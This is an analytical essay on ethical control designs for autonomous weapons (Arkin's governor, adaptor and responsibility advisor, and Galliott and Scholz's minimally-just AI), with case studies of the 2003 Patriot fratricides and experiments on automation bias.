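The ethical governor checks an attack before the robot fires. Arkin's group also designed two components for when that check fails or a person overrules it. The ethical adaptor takes weapons away from a robot after an attack does more damage than expected. The responsibility advisor requires people to accept responsibility before a mission and again before an override. Jai Galliott and Jason Scholz, who work on military technology in Australia, have proposed a much simpler weapon. It would refuse only to attack people and things that the law plainly protects, and its users would make every other decision.

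### Taking weapons away from the robot

The adaptor keeps a running score that Arkin's group calls "guilt". Arkin, Ulam and Wagner explain in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* that the robot feels nothing and the score is only a number that changes what the robot may do. The score rises when an operator or another friendly soldier criticises the robot's conduct, or when an attack does more damage than the governor predicted.

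After each attack, the robot estimates the damage from its own sensors, reports by troops on the ground and any other intelligence. For each type of damage, such as civilian deaths or harm to civilian buildings, the score rises if

d − d̂ > t

where d is the damage observed, d̂ is the damage predicted before firing, and t is a tolerance. If the tolerance for civilian deaths is zero, one more death than predicted is enough.

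The score then rises by a × (β − θ). Here β measures the harm and θ is a threshold that someone sets for each robot before the mission. The factor a is 1 on a mission of low military necessity, 0.75 on one of medium necessity and 0.5 on one of high necessity, so the score rises more slowly when the mission matters more. Arkin's group adapted the formula from a psychological model of how likely a person is to feel guilty. To obtain β, the software adds up four kinds of harm, and an operator's criticism can increase the total. The prototype used these weights:

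| Harm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Each friendly casualty | Infinite |
| Each civilian casualty | 1 |
| Civilian casualties beyond what the target justified, for each level of underestimate | 50 |
| Damage to civilian buildings beyond what the target justified, for each level of underestimate | 25 |

The robot's weapons are grouped by how destructive they are, and each group has a threshold. When the score passes that threshold, the robot cannot use those weapons for the rest of the mission. The most destructive group has the lowest threshold. At the maximum score, which was 100 in the prototype, the robot cannot use any weapons and can only do work such as reconnaissance. The score cannot fall during a mission, so the robot stays disarmed until people have reviewed the mission, unless an operator overrides the adaptor and agrees to answer for it in an external review.

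Arkin's group tried this out on a simulated unmanned helicopter that carried GBU bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun between two kill zones. The mission was of medium necessity. In the first zone the helicopter dropped a bomb, after predicting no civilian deaths and no excessive damage to buildings. Ground troops then found that two civilians had died, and the helicopter's sensors showed a badly damaged building. Both results were one level worse than predicted. Leaving out θ, as the published calculation does, the score rose by

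0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

The score was above the threshold for the bombs, so the helicopter lost the use of them. In the second zone it had to use a Hellfire missile, which also killed more civilians than predicted. The score reached 100, and the helicopter lost the use of its remaining weapons.

Without bombs, the governor's search has to start with the Hellfire, which also corrects the fault in the search that led to the taxi driver's death. Unfortunately, the adaptor makes this correction only after somebody has died.

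Arkin and his co-authors chose the weights arbitrarily, as placeholders, but the formula's structure is open to criticism. Of the 57.75 points, only 1.5 come from the two dead civilians. Another 37.5 come from underestimating civilian casualties, and 18.75 from the building. The robot loses its weapons mainly because its prediction was wrong. If it had correctly predicted two deaths, the comparison would have triggered no increase. Even if each predicted death added a point to β, it would take 134 to disarm the robot on a mission of medium necessity.

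This approach has some merit, because proportionality allows some civilian deaths and a robot whose predictions keep failing should probably stop shooting. But the adaptor cannot detect an error in the limits. If someone has given a minor target the highest grade of military necessity, the robot can kill a large number of civilians and keep the use of its bombs because it predicted those deaths accurately.

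The factor a is harder to defend. The same bombing would add 77 points on a mission of low necessity and 38.5 on one of high necessity. Two such bombings would disarm a robot on the low-necessity mission, but a robot on the high-necessity mission could carry out three. The governor's rules already allow more damage when a target is of high necessity, and the large weights apply only to damage beyond that limit. Military necessity therefore counts twice, because it raises the limit and also reduces the penalty for exceeding it.

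The adaptor also lets the robot continue after its first serious mistake, with smaller weapons and without asking anyone, whereas United States policy requires a weapon to stop or consult an operator if it cannot keep to its commander's intentions. The mistake may have nothing to do with the size of the weapon. If a robot bombed a school because its map was outdated, it would still have that map and could attack another school with a chain gun. Arkin's group intended the review after each mission to produce new prohibitions, which could correct such errors, but had not built that part. Arkin and colleagues defend the adaptor as better than having no such mechanism, which seems right.

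### Accepting responsibility before the mission

Someone must still answer for an attack after the adaptor has adjusted the robot's behavior for the next one. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that it would be unjust to hold a commander responsible for what a fully autonomous robot does. Arkin's group replies that people can accept responsibility in advance, provided they know what they are accepting. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan describe software for this purpose.

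An operator logs in with a name, a military identity number and the date of their last training, which a server verifies. The operator chooses a mission from a list that a commander has approved. The software then shows each obligation to use force in plain language, along with accounts of real events that show what can go wrong. The operator must tick a box to accept each obligation. Next, the operator reads and accepts any prohibition that has changed since their training. Finally, the operator types their name to take responsibility for the mission, and the software sends the rules to the governor.

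The operator does not review every prohibition each time, because training covers the permanent ones. The operator looks more closely at the obligations, because only they give the robot a reason to kill. The people who write the rules of engagement and those who translate them into code are also responsible. This matters because the operator accepts the plain-language description, not the formula the robot follows.

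Arkin's group tested the software by having an experimenter log in as a naive user. In the cemetery scenario, the software displayed both the obligation to attack enemy fighters and the prohibition on attacks near cultural property. A second scenario came from a video of an American Apache helicopter firing at three men who were planting a bomb. Its fire killed two and wounded the third, and the pilot was then instructed to kill the wounded man. In this scenario, the software displayed the user's obligations towards prisoners and the wounded.

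This test checked whether the right text appeared on the screen. The group said it was continuing with experiments on whether people who saw the advice obeyed the laws of war more often than people who did not. That question matters much more, because a user can tick every box without reading anything.

Even an attentive operator might fairly object to being blamed if the robot mistakes a film crew's camera for a rocket launcher. A typed name identifies the person who authorised the mission, but Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to blame them. Arkin's best reply is that the operator can know in advance how the robot will apply its rules, because people can inspect them and the robot does not learn during a mission. This works well for the rules but less well for the camera, because inspecting the rules does not reveal which objects the perception software will misidentify. Arkin's group concedes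 that it would be naive to expect the advisor to solve every problem of responsibility.

### The four combinations

The advisor also controls overrides. An operator can overrule the governor to make the robot fire or stop, but overruling it to fire is deliberately much harder.

To override a veto and fire, two authorised people, ideally the operator and their immediate superior, must each send a coded message, in the right order. Neither message may come from the robot's launch platform. The software lists every prohibition the attack would violate, explains why, and cites the relevant law if the operator asks. The operator must tick off each prohibition. The software shows a further warning before the weapon fires, and reports the override to US military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin told Hyman, a science writer, that he hoped the report to military lawyers would discourage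 soldiers from making illegal attacks.

To stop an attack that the governor has permitted, one operator presses one control. No explanation or second signature has to come first.

Arkin's group sets out the four possible combinations. The group assigns responsibility explicitly for missions and overrides, and the same reasoning extends to attacks that do not take place:

| Governor's verdict | Operator's order | Result | Who accepts responsibility |
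|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | None | The robot holds fire | The operator who authorised the mission and the people who wrote the rules, if the refusal was a mistake |
| Hold fire | Override | The robot fires | The operator and the superior who approved the override |
| Fire | None | The robot fires | The operator who authorised the mission, and the rule-writers and programmers for faults in the rules |
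| Fire | Override | The robot holds fire | The operator who stopped the attack |

Suppose an enemy convoy stops where the robot's map shows a mosque, and the governor blocks an attack. If the operator does nothing, the convoy drives away. The mosque may have burned down years ago, in which case the robot has missed a lawful target because its map was out of date. The convoy may later kill friendly soldiers, but the robot has not harmed a civilian.

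If the operator and a superior order the attack anyway, the robot stops being autonomous in Arkin's sense and becomes an extension of the soldier. The operator and the superior accept all responsibility for the attack. They can't claim they didn't know about the mosque, because they had to tick a box about it.

If the governor permits the attack and the operator does nothing, the robot fires under the responsibility that the operator accepted before the mission. It fires whether the operator was watching and agreed with the attack or was asleep. Responsibility is hardest to assign in this combination of permission and inaction. Superiors also bear some responsibility. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points to articles 86 and 87 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which deal with failure to act and the duties of commanders.

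An operator who sees a school bus behind the convoy and stops the attack is doing what the rule on precautions requires. If the bus turns out to be a rusting wreck, the operator has let an enemy convoy escape and may have disobeyed the rules of engagement, but has not broken the laws of war.

The two kinds of override therefore deserve different treatment. Holding fire is rarely unlawful, while firing may be a war crime. A stopped attack can also often go ahead ten minutes later, but a completed attack cannot be undone. Many people would add that killing a civilian is worse than failing to prevent an enemy from killing one, but that moral claim is more controversial, and the case for two keys does not depend on it.

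If a convoy is about to open fire on a crowded village, an operator who mistakenly stops an attack on it may cause more deaths than one who wrongly overrides a veto. Arkin reasonably accepts this risk in his design, because an emergency stop that needed two people's approval would come too late to be much use.

Arkin's group implements the override with the "exclusive or" function, which could undermine the design because an override reverses whatever the governor has decided. Suppose the governor permits an attack, the operator uses the override to stop it, and the governor then detects a civilian and withdraws permission itself. If the override is still active, it now turns "hold fire" into "fire". The two-key check should prevent this if the software checks the governor's current decision before each shot. A separate stop command would be safer. The robot would fire only if G ∧ ¬S, where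 G is the governor's permission and S is the stop command, so a change in the governor's decision could not cancel the operator's stop.

### Should anyone be able to override a veto?

Arkin's group thinks it may be wise to leave the override to fire out of the design, so that the robot would err only on the side of holding fire. The group includes the option because the philosopher Michael Walzer argues that leaders may override the laws of war only in the face of an "imminent catastrophe", and must then bear the guilt. On this view, a robot should never decide to break the law, but a human commander or statesman might have to.

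Imminent catastrophes are rare, so most overrides would probably be meant to correct the governor's mistakes. The governor may have protected a hospital that soldiers are using to launch rockets, or a mosque that no longer exists. In such cases, the commander claims that the attack is lawful, whereas a commander who invokes Walzer admits that it is unlawful and wants to carry it out anyway.

These claims need different checks. The first is about facts and law, so the software could require evidence, such as a recent photograph of the mosque or a record of the warning to the hospital. The second does not depend on evidence of this kind, and an operator and an immediate superior probably should not be able to make that decision by themselves. Walzer was writing about catastrophes, and most situations involving a convoy are not that serious. Arkin's design puts both claims through the same procedure.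 A better design would include an override for correcting mistaken vetoes but none for knowingly breaking the law.

### Minimally-just AI

Galliott and Scholz avoid much of this machinery by giving the weapon far less to decide. They call their proposal "minimally-just" AI, or MinAI, and contrast it with "maximally-just" AI, of which they consider Arkin's governor the most advanced prototype. A maximally-just machine works out everything that is ethically permissible, including whether an attack is proportionate, while a minimally-just weapon works only with what is impermissible. People choose the target through the normal military process. The weapon carries out the order unless it unexpectedly detects a protected symbol, a protected site or a signal of surrender in the target area, in which case it follows a failsafe instruction and records what happened.

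They give three main reasons for preferring the smaller machine. Proportionality and rules of engagement are difficult to compute, and a machine that has to settle conflicts between them has more chances to make a fatal error. Neural networks might one day handle such conflicts, but their decisions are hard to explain. And soldiers who leave hard moral decisions to a machine may gradually lose the ability to make them, which would be disastrous if the machine failed.

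They exaggerate the contrast with Arkin by describing his governor's logic as complex. His group says that the prototype needs only first-order predicate logic, which handles statements such as "every target near a hospital is forbidden". People also set the military necessity of the prototype's targets. The more important difference is that the governor can let a robot attack a target the robot has found itself, whereas MinAI can only stop an attack that a person has ordered. If a MinAI weapon aborts at the wrong moment, that attack is wasted.

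*Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) illustrates the trade-off outside warfare by comparing simulated rescue vehicles that may depart from a user's orders. In the example, the user sends a vehicle to fetch a man called John. A vehicle whose only moral rule is to avoid hazardous ground takes a detour and still rescues him. Another avoids hazards and looks for other people to save, so it turns aside for a woman called Sheila and misses John's deadline. This supports Galliott and Scholz's worry that extra moral aims create extra conflicts. But a third vehicle, which helps others only when that does not endanger its assignment, rescues John and then a second man. The most elaborate vehicle did best, but only after its designers had found the right rule, which in a war they would have to do before anyone got hurt.

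Galliott and Scholz give an odd mixture of examples: a missile that hits a Red Cross facility, a guided bomb that destroys a railway bridge as a passenger train crosses it, bombs that strike religious sites, a stolen police pistol, school shootings, and vehicles that terrorists drive into crowds. The missile is the clearest case for MinAI, because it would only have to recognise an emblem and turn away. A pistol that fires only for its owner is a good idea, but it depends more on a lock than on ethical constraints. The guided bomb would have to recognise a moving train, which carries no protective emblem, so even this example goes beyond the short list of symbols and signals that makes MinAI simple.

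Galliott and Scholz make a strong point about existing weapons. Many guided missiles in use today will hit a hospital if someone enters the wrong coordinates, yet critics usually compare autonomous weapons with careful soldiers. A missile with a red-cross detector would be no more dangerous than the same missile without one, as long as people did not become less careful. Galliott and Scholz want the reviews that states must conduct under article 36 to consider such detectors as a recommended standard. In *Lawful Operational Safeguards in AI Systems*, Nardacci (2026) goes further and suggests that systematically leaving out achievable safeguards for recognising surrender may itself deserve legal scrutiny. This is one advocate's proposal and not established law.

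Responsibility is also simpler under MinAI, since a person has ordered every attack. Under guidelines in *The Case for Ethical AI in the Military* (Galliott and Scholz, 2020), military commanders make any decision to sacrifice specific lives, and commanders, developers and defence departments are accountable for ethical weapons. If a MinAI missile kills civilians who show no emblem, the commander who ordered the attack cannot blame the weapon for choosing the target.

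### A van marked with a red cross

Suppose a commander hears that six armed men have climbed into a white van. A drone finds a white van with a red cross on its roof. The commander believes the fighters are inside and wants to attack.

This may not be the van carrying the six men. Even if it is, that alone would not make it a lawful target, because ambulances carry wounded fighters, whom the law protects. If the men are healthy and are using the red cross to reach the battle, the van may be a lawful target, but the law on medical vehicles, like the law on hospitals, normally requires a warning first.

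The adaptor contributes nothing before the attack. If the governor has a rule about the emblem, it blocks the attack. If it has no such rule, or the camera misses the cross, the drone fires. If the van was carrying three patients, ground troops report their deaths, and the drone had predicted no civilian casualties, then on a mission of medium necessity the score rises by 0.75 × (3 + 50) = 39.75. The drone may lose the use of its bombs, depending on their threshold, but it still has no rule about red crosses. If no troops reach the wreck, the drone will probably record three dead enemies and leave the score at zero.

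The responsibility advisor gives the patients a better chance. To override the governor's veto, the commander and a superior have to read the rule about medical vehicles and accept responsibility for breaking it. Their report goes to the lawyers. These steps might deter a commander who was merely impatient. But if both officers rely on the same report about the white van, the second signature adds little protection. The second officer should have to obtain separate evidence, or at least ask how anyone knows that this is the right van.

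The result under MinAI depends on what the commander has told the weapon. If the commander had not noticed the cross, the weapon would detect it unexpectedly and abort. In this case, the commander knows about the cross and has decided that it is a trick. The targeting process has already taken the cross into account, so it is no longer unexpected and the weapon attacks. MinAI does not prevent the attack if the commander is wrong about who is inside the van.

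Galliott and Scholz accept this because they want people to decide such questions. But their weapon therefore offers less protection than the description "it will not attack a red cross" suggests. It could still attack one if the commander expected it to be there, and this exception covers the commander who is most likely to attack an ambulance on purpose.

None of the three designs establishes who is in the van. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) proposes a shared communications network on which medical organisations, soldiers and machines could report and verify the positions of protected people and vehicles. If the ambulance service had registered the van and could confirm its journey, the commander would have better evidence than the van's white roof. Fighters might still steal a registered ambulance, but the commander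 could ask the service whether one was missing.

### Mistaken refusals and false emblems

Soldiers will object that a weapon that refuses a lawful attack can get them killed. The share of refusals that are mistaken depends on how often there is a real emblem at the target. Suppose commanders order 1,000 attacks, and in 10 of them nobody has noticed a red cross at the target. The detector finds 9 of the 10, but it also falsely reports a cross in 1% of the other 990 attacks, or about 10 times. More than half of the refusals are then mistakes.

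The detector is worth keeping on when checking a target again takes two minutes and the enemy is not going anywhere, because sparing nine protected sites justifies ten short delays. Commanders might still conclude that it is useless and switch it off. Delays are much more dangerous for soldiers under fire, who are also the most likely to attack a hospital by mistake. Devitt and her co-authors report that the American attack on the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in 2015 and most of the attacks on hospitals in Yemen came during fast-moving operations, when lists of protected sites are hard to consult. If soldiers disable the detector whenever they are in a hurry, it will therefore be off when it would be most useful.

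The enemy may also paint red crosses on ammunition trucks. Galliott and Scholz answer that this is perfidy, which the law already forbids, and that an army can check suspicious emblems against the Red Cross's own information. Once the army has identified an emblem as false, the weapon no longer treats it as unexpected. This is a good answer, but it relies on the same exception that let the commander attack the van. Removing the exception would protect every ammunition truck with a red cross, while letting any commander use it would leave ambulances unprotected from a commander who is sure of himself. Requiring independent evidence for the exception would help with both problems.

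A more technical trick is to alter an object so that a neural network classifies it as something other than what people see. Galliott and Scholz discuss an experiment in which stickers and marks that looked like wear made a classifier read every stop sign as a 45-mph speed-limit sign. Someone could similarly hide a red cross from a weapon, or paint one that only the weapon could recognise. They note that other researchers found no errors when they tested the same signs on a system that first located the sign and then classified it. This suggests that the trick is harder outside a laboratory, but a determined enemy might still find an attack that works. Galliott and Scholz want to publish the detectors and their data so that everyone can test them, though this would let the enemy test them too.

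They are less convincing about an enemy who shoots at the weapon's sensor. They say that a humanitarian object does not fight back, so anyone who shoots in self-defence has shown that the protection is unnecessary. But guards outside a hospital may well shoot at an incoming missile, and the patients inside have done nothing to lose their protection.

An enemy could exploit Arkin's adaptor in a different way. Because its score can only rise, an enemy who learns how it works could move civilians next to a target just after the robot has made its prediction. Two attacks that killed civilians this way might disarm the robot, which would give the enemy a reason to endanger them beyond using them as ordinary human shields. An operator could override the lock-out, but would have to decide whether the robot had been unlucky, deceived or bad at predicting.

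### Operators who stop checking

Galliott and Scholz's 2020 chapter itself lists complacency among the potential consequences of MinAI, and *Ethical analysis of AI-based systems for military use* lists automation bias and automation complacency among the problems of military AI. A commander might spend less time looking for hospitals because the missile will scan for them anyway. Accidents with Patriot missile batteries in Iraq in 2003 suggest that this worry is realistic.

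With the numbers above, a detector that finds 90% of unnoticed emblems cuts the attacks on them from 10 in 1,000 to 1. Complacency would cancel that benefit only if commanders overlooked 100 emblems, ten times as many as before, which seems unlikely. But complacency would also endanger farmers, refugees and children, who do not wear emblems. The detector does not protect them, so any loss of care makes them worse off, and MinAI could increase total civilian deaths even if it saves patients.

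The responsibility advisor has a related weakness, because someone who has ticked the same boxes before fifty missions is unlikely to read them carefully before the fifty-first. The software could instead ask questions, such as what the operator would do if the convoy stopped beside a school, and refuse to start the mission after a wrong answer. It could also occasionally include a false rule to test whether the operator notices. Reporting overrides to lawyers may keep people honest about them, because overrides should be rare enough for a lawyer to read each report, but this doesn't help with attacks that the governor permits and nobody questions.

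### Violations that no machine detects

Most civilians in danger are not near a red cross emblem. Devitt and her co-authors describe an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents in which forces that were trying to obey the law caused civilian casualties. In some, the forces had judged that the military gain outweighed the harm, but in the vast majority they had failed to notice civilians or had mistaken them for fighters. MinAI would have prevented few of these incidents unless the civilians were near an emblem or were surrendering.

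A weapon may fail to recognise even a marked hospital. The Médecins Sans Frontières hospital and several hospitals in Yemen had reported their positions and displayed a protective sign before the attacks. A coloured sign may not show up on an infrared sensor, and dust or cloud can hide it from an ordinary camera. Manufacturers could add a second sensor, and hospitals could use markings that show up in infrared or send a radio signal. These changes would be easier than teaching a machine to judge proportionality, but they would help established hospitals more than a surgeon working in a tent.

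None of the three designs would help the patients in the gymnasium, from the earlier example, before the attack. Their building has no emblem for MinAI to detect. The governor has no prohibition to apply, so the responsibility advisor has no override to warn about, and the drone fires. Its camera then shows a burning armoured vehicle and a large hole in the roof of a building marked on its map as a school. Unless somebody goes inside and reports the dead, the adaptor will add 18.75 points for the damage to the roof.

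## Patriot missile batteries in Iraq, 2003

Arkin tested his designs only in simulations. The Patriot, an American air-defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles, provides evidence from a real war. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing all three crew members. Soldiers were supervising the batteries both times and had the power to prevent the launches.

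The Patriot's rules determined how the computer classified an object and when the battery could shoot at it. They were not ethical constraints, and none of them protected hospitals or civilians. But they worked much like the rules in Arkin's governor, because the computer checked its sensor readings against conditions that people had written in advance. The two accidents show how well the trained soldiers, in wartime, caught the mistakes of a machine that was following its rules, but they can't show whether a rule about hospitals would work.

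### How a battery decided what to shoot

A Patriot's radar follows each object it detects as a "track", and the computer classifies the track by its speed, path and other characteristics. The battery also sends out a coded radio signal, which equipment on friendly aircraft answers automatically. This system is called Identification Friend or Foe (IFF). A missile can't answer, so silence counts as evidence that the track is hostile. For an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, the rule as the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes it amounts roughly to

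hostile ⇔ P ∧ ¬R

where P means that the flight profile fits the stored criteria and R means that the object has answered the IFF signal.

The crew sees a symbol on a screen, and what it can do next depends on the operating mode. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it, so it is not an autonomous weapon under the definition used here. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it a supervised autonomous weapon. Operators can also abort a missile in flight. But Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on air defence for the US Army for more than 35 years, complains that automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing and gives the crew few points at which to influence an engagement.

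The Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there are no friendly aircraft to hit by mistake. The Patriot operates in much more crowded airspace. When the Army fielded it in 1984, official guidance was not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for a person to manage every step of the defence. According to Hawley, the Army was far too pleased with the results and then reduced the training and experience of its crews. In an unpublished 1992 paper, he had warned against relying on the automatic mode. A technical specialist from the team that investigated the 2003 accidents later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

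Hawley's account supports his own judgment, but the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reached a similar conclusion. It found that the battery's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The board thought this suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for the war in Iraq.

### The British Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Tornado jet was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. It had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet, when a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw it displayed as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

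The criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were too broad. Programmers had based them on the many such missiles available around the world rather than the ones Iraq was likely to have, and a descending Tornado met them. The RAF's board of inquiry also thought the rules of engagement weren't robust enough to stop a crew from firing at a friendly aircraft in self-defence.

The identification equipment failed on both sides. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. It had passed a check on the ground, and the navigator had set the switches correctly. The battery could send the encrypted signal, Mode 4, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, the simpler signal that all coalition aircraft used. The Mode 1 codes would not have saved the Tornado if the power failure had disabled its whole IFF system, but the board still judged that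 their absence made the accident more likely.

The Army had made things worse by training the crew to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The crew had practised recognising threats in general, but not false alarms or the specific threats from Iraq. The board believed that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado changed course.

The crew also had few ways to check the computer. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their battalion headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The Ministry of Defence concluded that the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF if they had had more information about the surrounding airspace.

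*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, a 2004 Defense Department story, reports that American investigators attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF and found that the Patriot crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement. That is accurate, but the failed IFF would have been harmless if the Patriot's criteria had not matched a descending jet. The British board also faulted the planners, who had routed returning aircraft without taking the Patriot batteries into account. The Tornado's crew did not know their IFF had failed, so they could not use the procedure for aircraft with a failed IFF.

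The computer followed its rule, as the drone did at the gymnasium. P was true and R was false, and the programmers had not allowed for a friendly aircraft that could not answer. A supervisor is supposed to catch this kind of case, but this crew had a minute to decide, with only a symbol to go on and instructions to trust it.

### The American F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before each launch. They had batteries keep their launchers on standby, so the computer could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk.

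According to Hawley, electromagnetic interference then made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries under its command were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its own seeker near the false missile's expected position and locked on to White's jet.

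The military investigation, however, traced the death to operators at two Patriot batteries, as Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that both batteries mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers violated standard launch procedures. The published summary did not explain the misidentification or specify the procedures.

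A better IFF might have saved White if the batteries were tracking his aircraft, but not if they were tracking nothing, because there would have been no aircraft at that spot to answer the signal. Hawley, who led the Army's later study of the human side of the accidents, explains much more than the official summary does, but his is one man's account and the summary is very short.

If Hawley is right, the human supervision meant as a safeguard triggered the launch. The tactical director had to remember that "ready" meant "fire" when a battery was in automatic mode. Arkin's override has a similar flaw, because its effect depends on the governor's state at that moment. A safer launcher would have required separate "ready" and "fire" commands before launching.

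An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it judged that there had been enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight and thinks the reprimand was unwarranted, because the crews in both accidents had done what the Army trained them to do. White's father, a combat pilot in Vietnam, told reporters that he did not hold the soldiers responsible. Their view seems fair about the launch, but the failure to abort is harder to judge without knowing what was on the screen. Either way, reprimanding one officer would have done nothing about the people who chose the automatic mode, designed the standby arrangement or shortened the training.

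This table separates the faults, following Hawley's account for the F/A-18:

| Kind of fault | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Missile criteria broad enough to fit a descending jet | Automatic mode fired once a launcher was ready |
| Identification equipment | Broken IFF on the aircraft, no Mode 1 codes in the battery | Interference produced a false missile track |
| Training | Crews learned to fire early and trust the computer | The tactical director did not know, or forgot, what the order would do |
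| Supervision | One minute to decide, without a wider picture of the air | The order that ended standby also launched the missile |

The Air Force then took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. They now needed permission for each engagement, and a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can give it. In Hawley's view this took the Patriot out of the fight. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

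### Forty-one thousand flights and nine missiles

The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights in the 30 days of the war and nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas the Patriots were defending. That is more than 4,000 flights for each missile. Real threats were even rarer than fighters in the town of 10,000 people, so false alarms are a problem for the same reason.

Suppose the computer detects every real missile, and also mistakes a friendly flight for a missile with probability f. The share of its alarms that are real is then

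9 / (9 + 41,000 × f)

| Flights mistaken for missiles | False alarms | Real missiles | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 9 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 9 | 69% |

If a classifier correctly identified 99.9% of friendly flights, more than four fifths of its alarms would still be false. Most alarms would be real only if it misidentified fewer than about one friendly flight in 4,600.

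The figures for actual launches are similar. Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements in the war, two of which hit friendly aircraft. Two losses in 41,000 flights is a rate of about 0.005%, yet 18% of the engagements were mistakes. (On his account the F/A-18 was not even a misclassified flight, so this is only a rough comparison. We also don't know how many false alarms crews recognised and ignored.)

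Each flight could also pass several batteries. The board put the number of times a Patriot might have observed a friendly aircraft "in the millions". If all 60 or so batteries had observed every flight, they would have made about 2.5 million observations, and an error rate of one in a million would have produced two or three false alarms.

The same classifier would deserve much more trust in a different war. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles, and the computer had mistaken one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile, a crew that fired at every alarm would have been right 96% of the time. The Army prepared its crews for something like that war, but Iraq fired only nine missiles. The reliability of an alarm also depends on how common that particular kind of threat is. If Iraq launched no anti-radiation missiles, every alarm for one was false, however good the classifier was.

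A good supervisor could prevent most of the attacks on friendly aircraft. With the classifier that produces 41 false alarms and nine real ones, a supervisor who approves every alarm lets the battery fire at 41 friendly aircraft. A supervisor who rejects 90% of the false alarms, but also mistakenly rejects 10% of the real ones, lets it fire at about four friendly aircraft and lets about one missile through.

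Arkin made his robot easy to stop and hard to make fire because holding fire is usually the safer mistake. A Patriot crew can't assume this, because letting a missile through may be much worse than missing the chance for a lawful attack. The coalition feared that Iraq's missiles carried chemical warheads, and one of those could have killed far more people than were aboard the Tornado. The soldiers who shot down the Tornado also thought it was a missile heading for them.

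To reject 90% of the false alarms, a supervisor needs information the computer lacks, such as the flight schedule or the fact that jets descend towards that base every night. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado might have learned more by waiting, but a working link to headquarters would have been a better remedy.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, is a plausible explanation for what the Patriot crews did. But the Army had told the crews to trust the machine, so it is hard to distinguish automation bias from obedience in this case. Experiments can at least test for the bias in people who have not been given such orders.

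In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave a task similar to a Patriot operator's to 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to decide.

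After most answers, an adviser recommended an identification, and the participant could then change their answer. The researchers randomly described the adviser as an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They also randomised whether the advice was correct.

Participants switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Participants who had got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time on an AI's advice, compared with 18% for those who had got them all right.

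Horowitz and Kahn interpret the curve as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. They may be right, but switching answers is a mistake only when the advice is wrong or when the person had good reason to prefer their own answer. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, compared with 2.5 expected from guessing, and someone who is nearly guessing loses little by taking advice. The curve is therefore better evidence of who listens to an AI than of who trusts it too much.

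Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, studied people more like the Patriot crews. In May 2025 they ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

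The cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9% of these trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. These rates include trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the researchers estimate that the cadets had about an 8% chance of following it and the public about 18%, after adjusting for differences such as age and sex. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, but the description made almost no difference to the public.

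This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that military training reduces automation bias. The cadets started out much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right compared with 52% for the public. The difference in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for this and for knowledge of AI. But West Point selects its students, fewer than half of those invited took part, and the public had done the survey three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove training was the cause. A trial that gave extra training to a randomly chosen half of the cadets would be a much better test.

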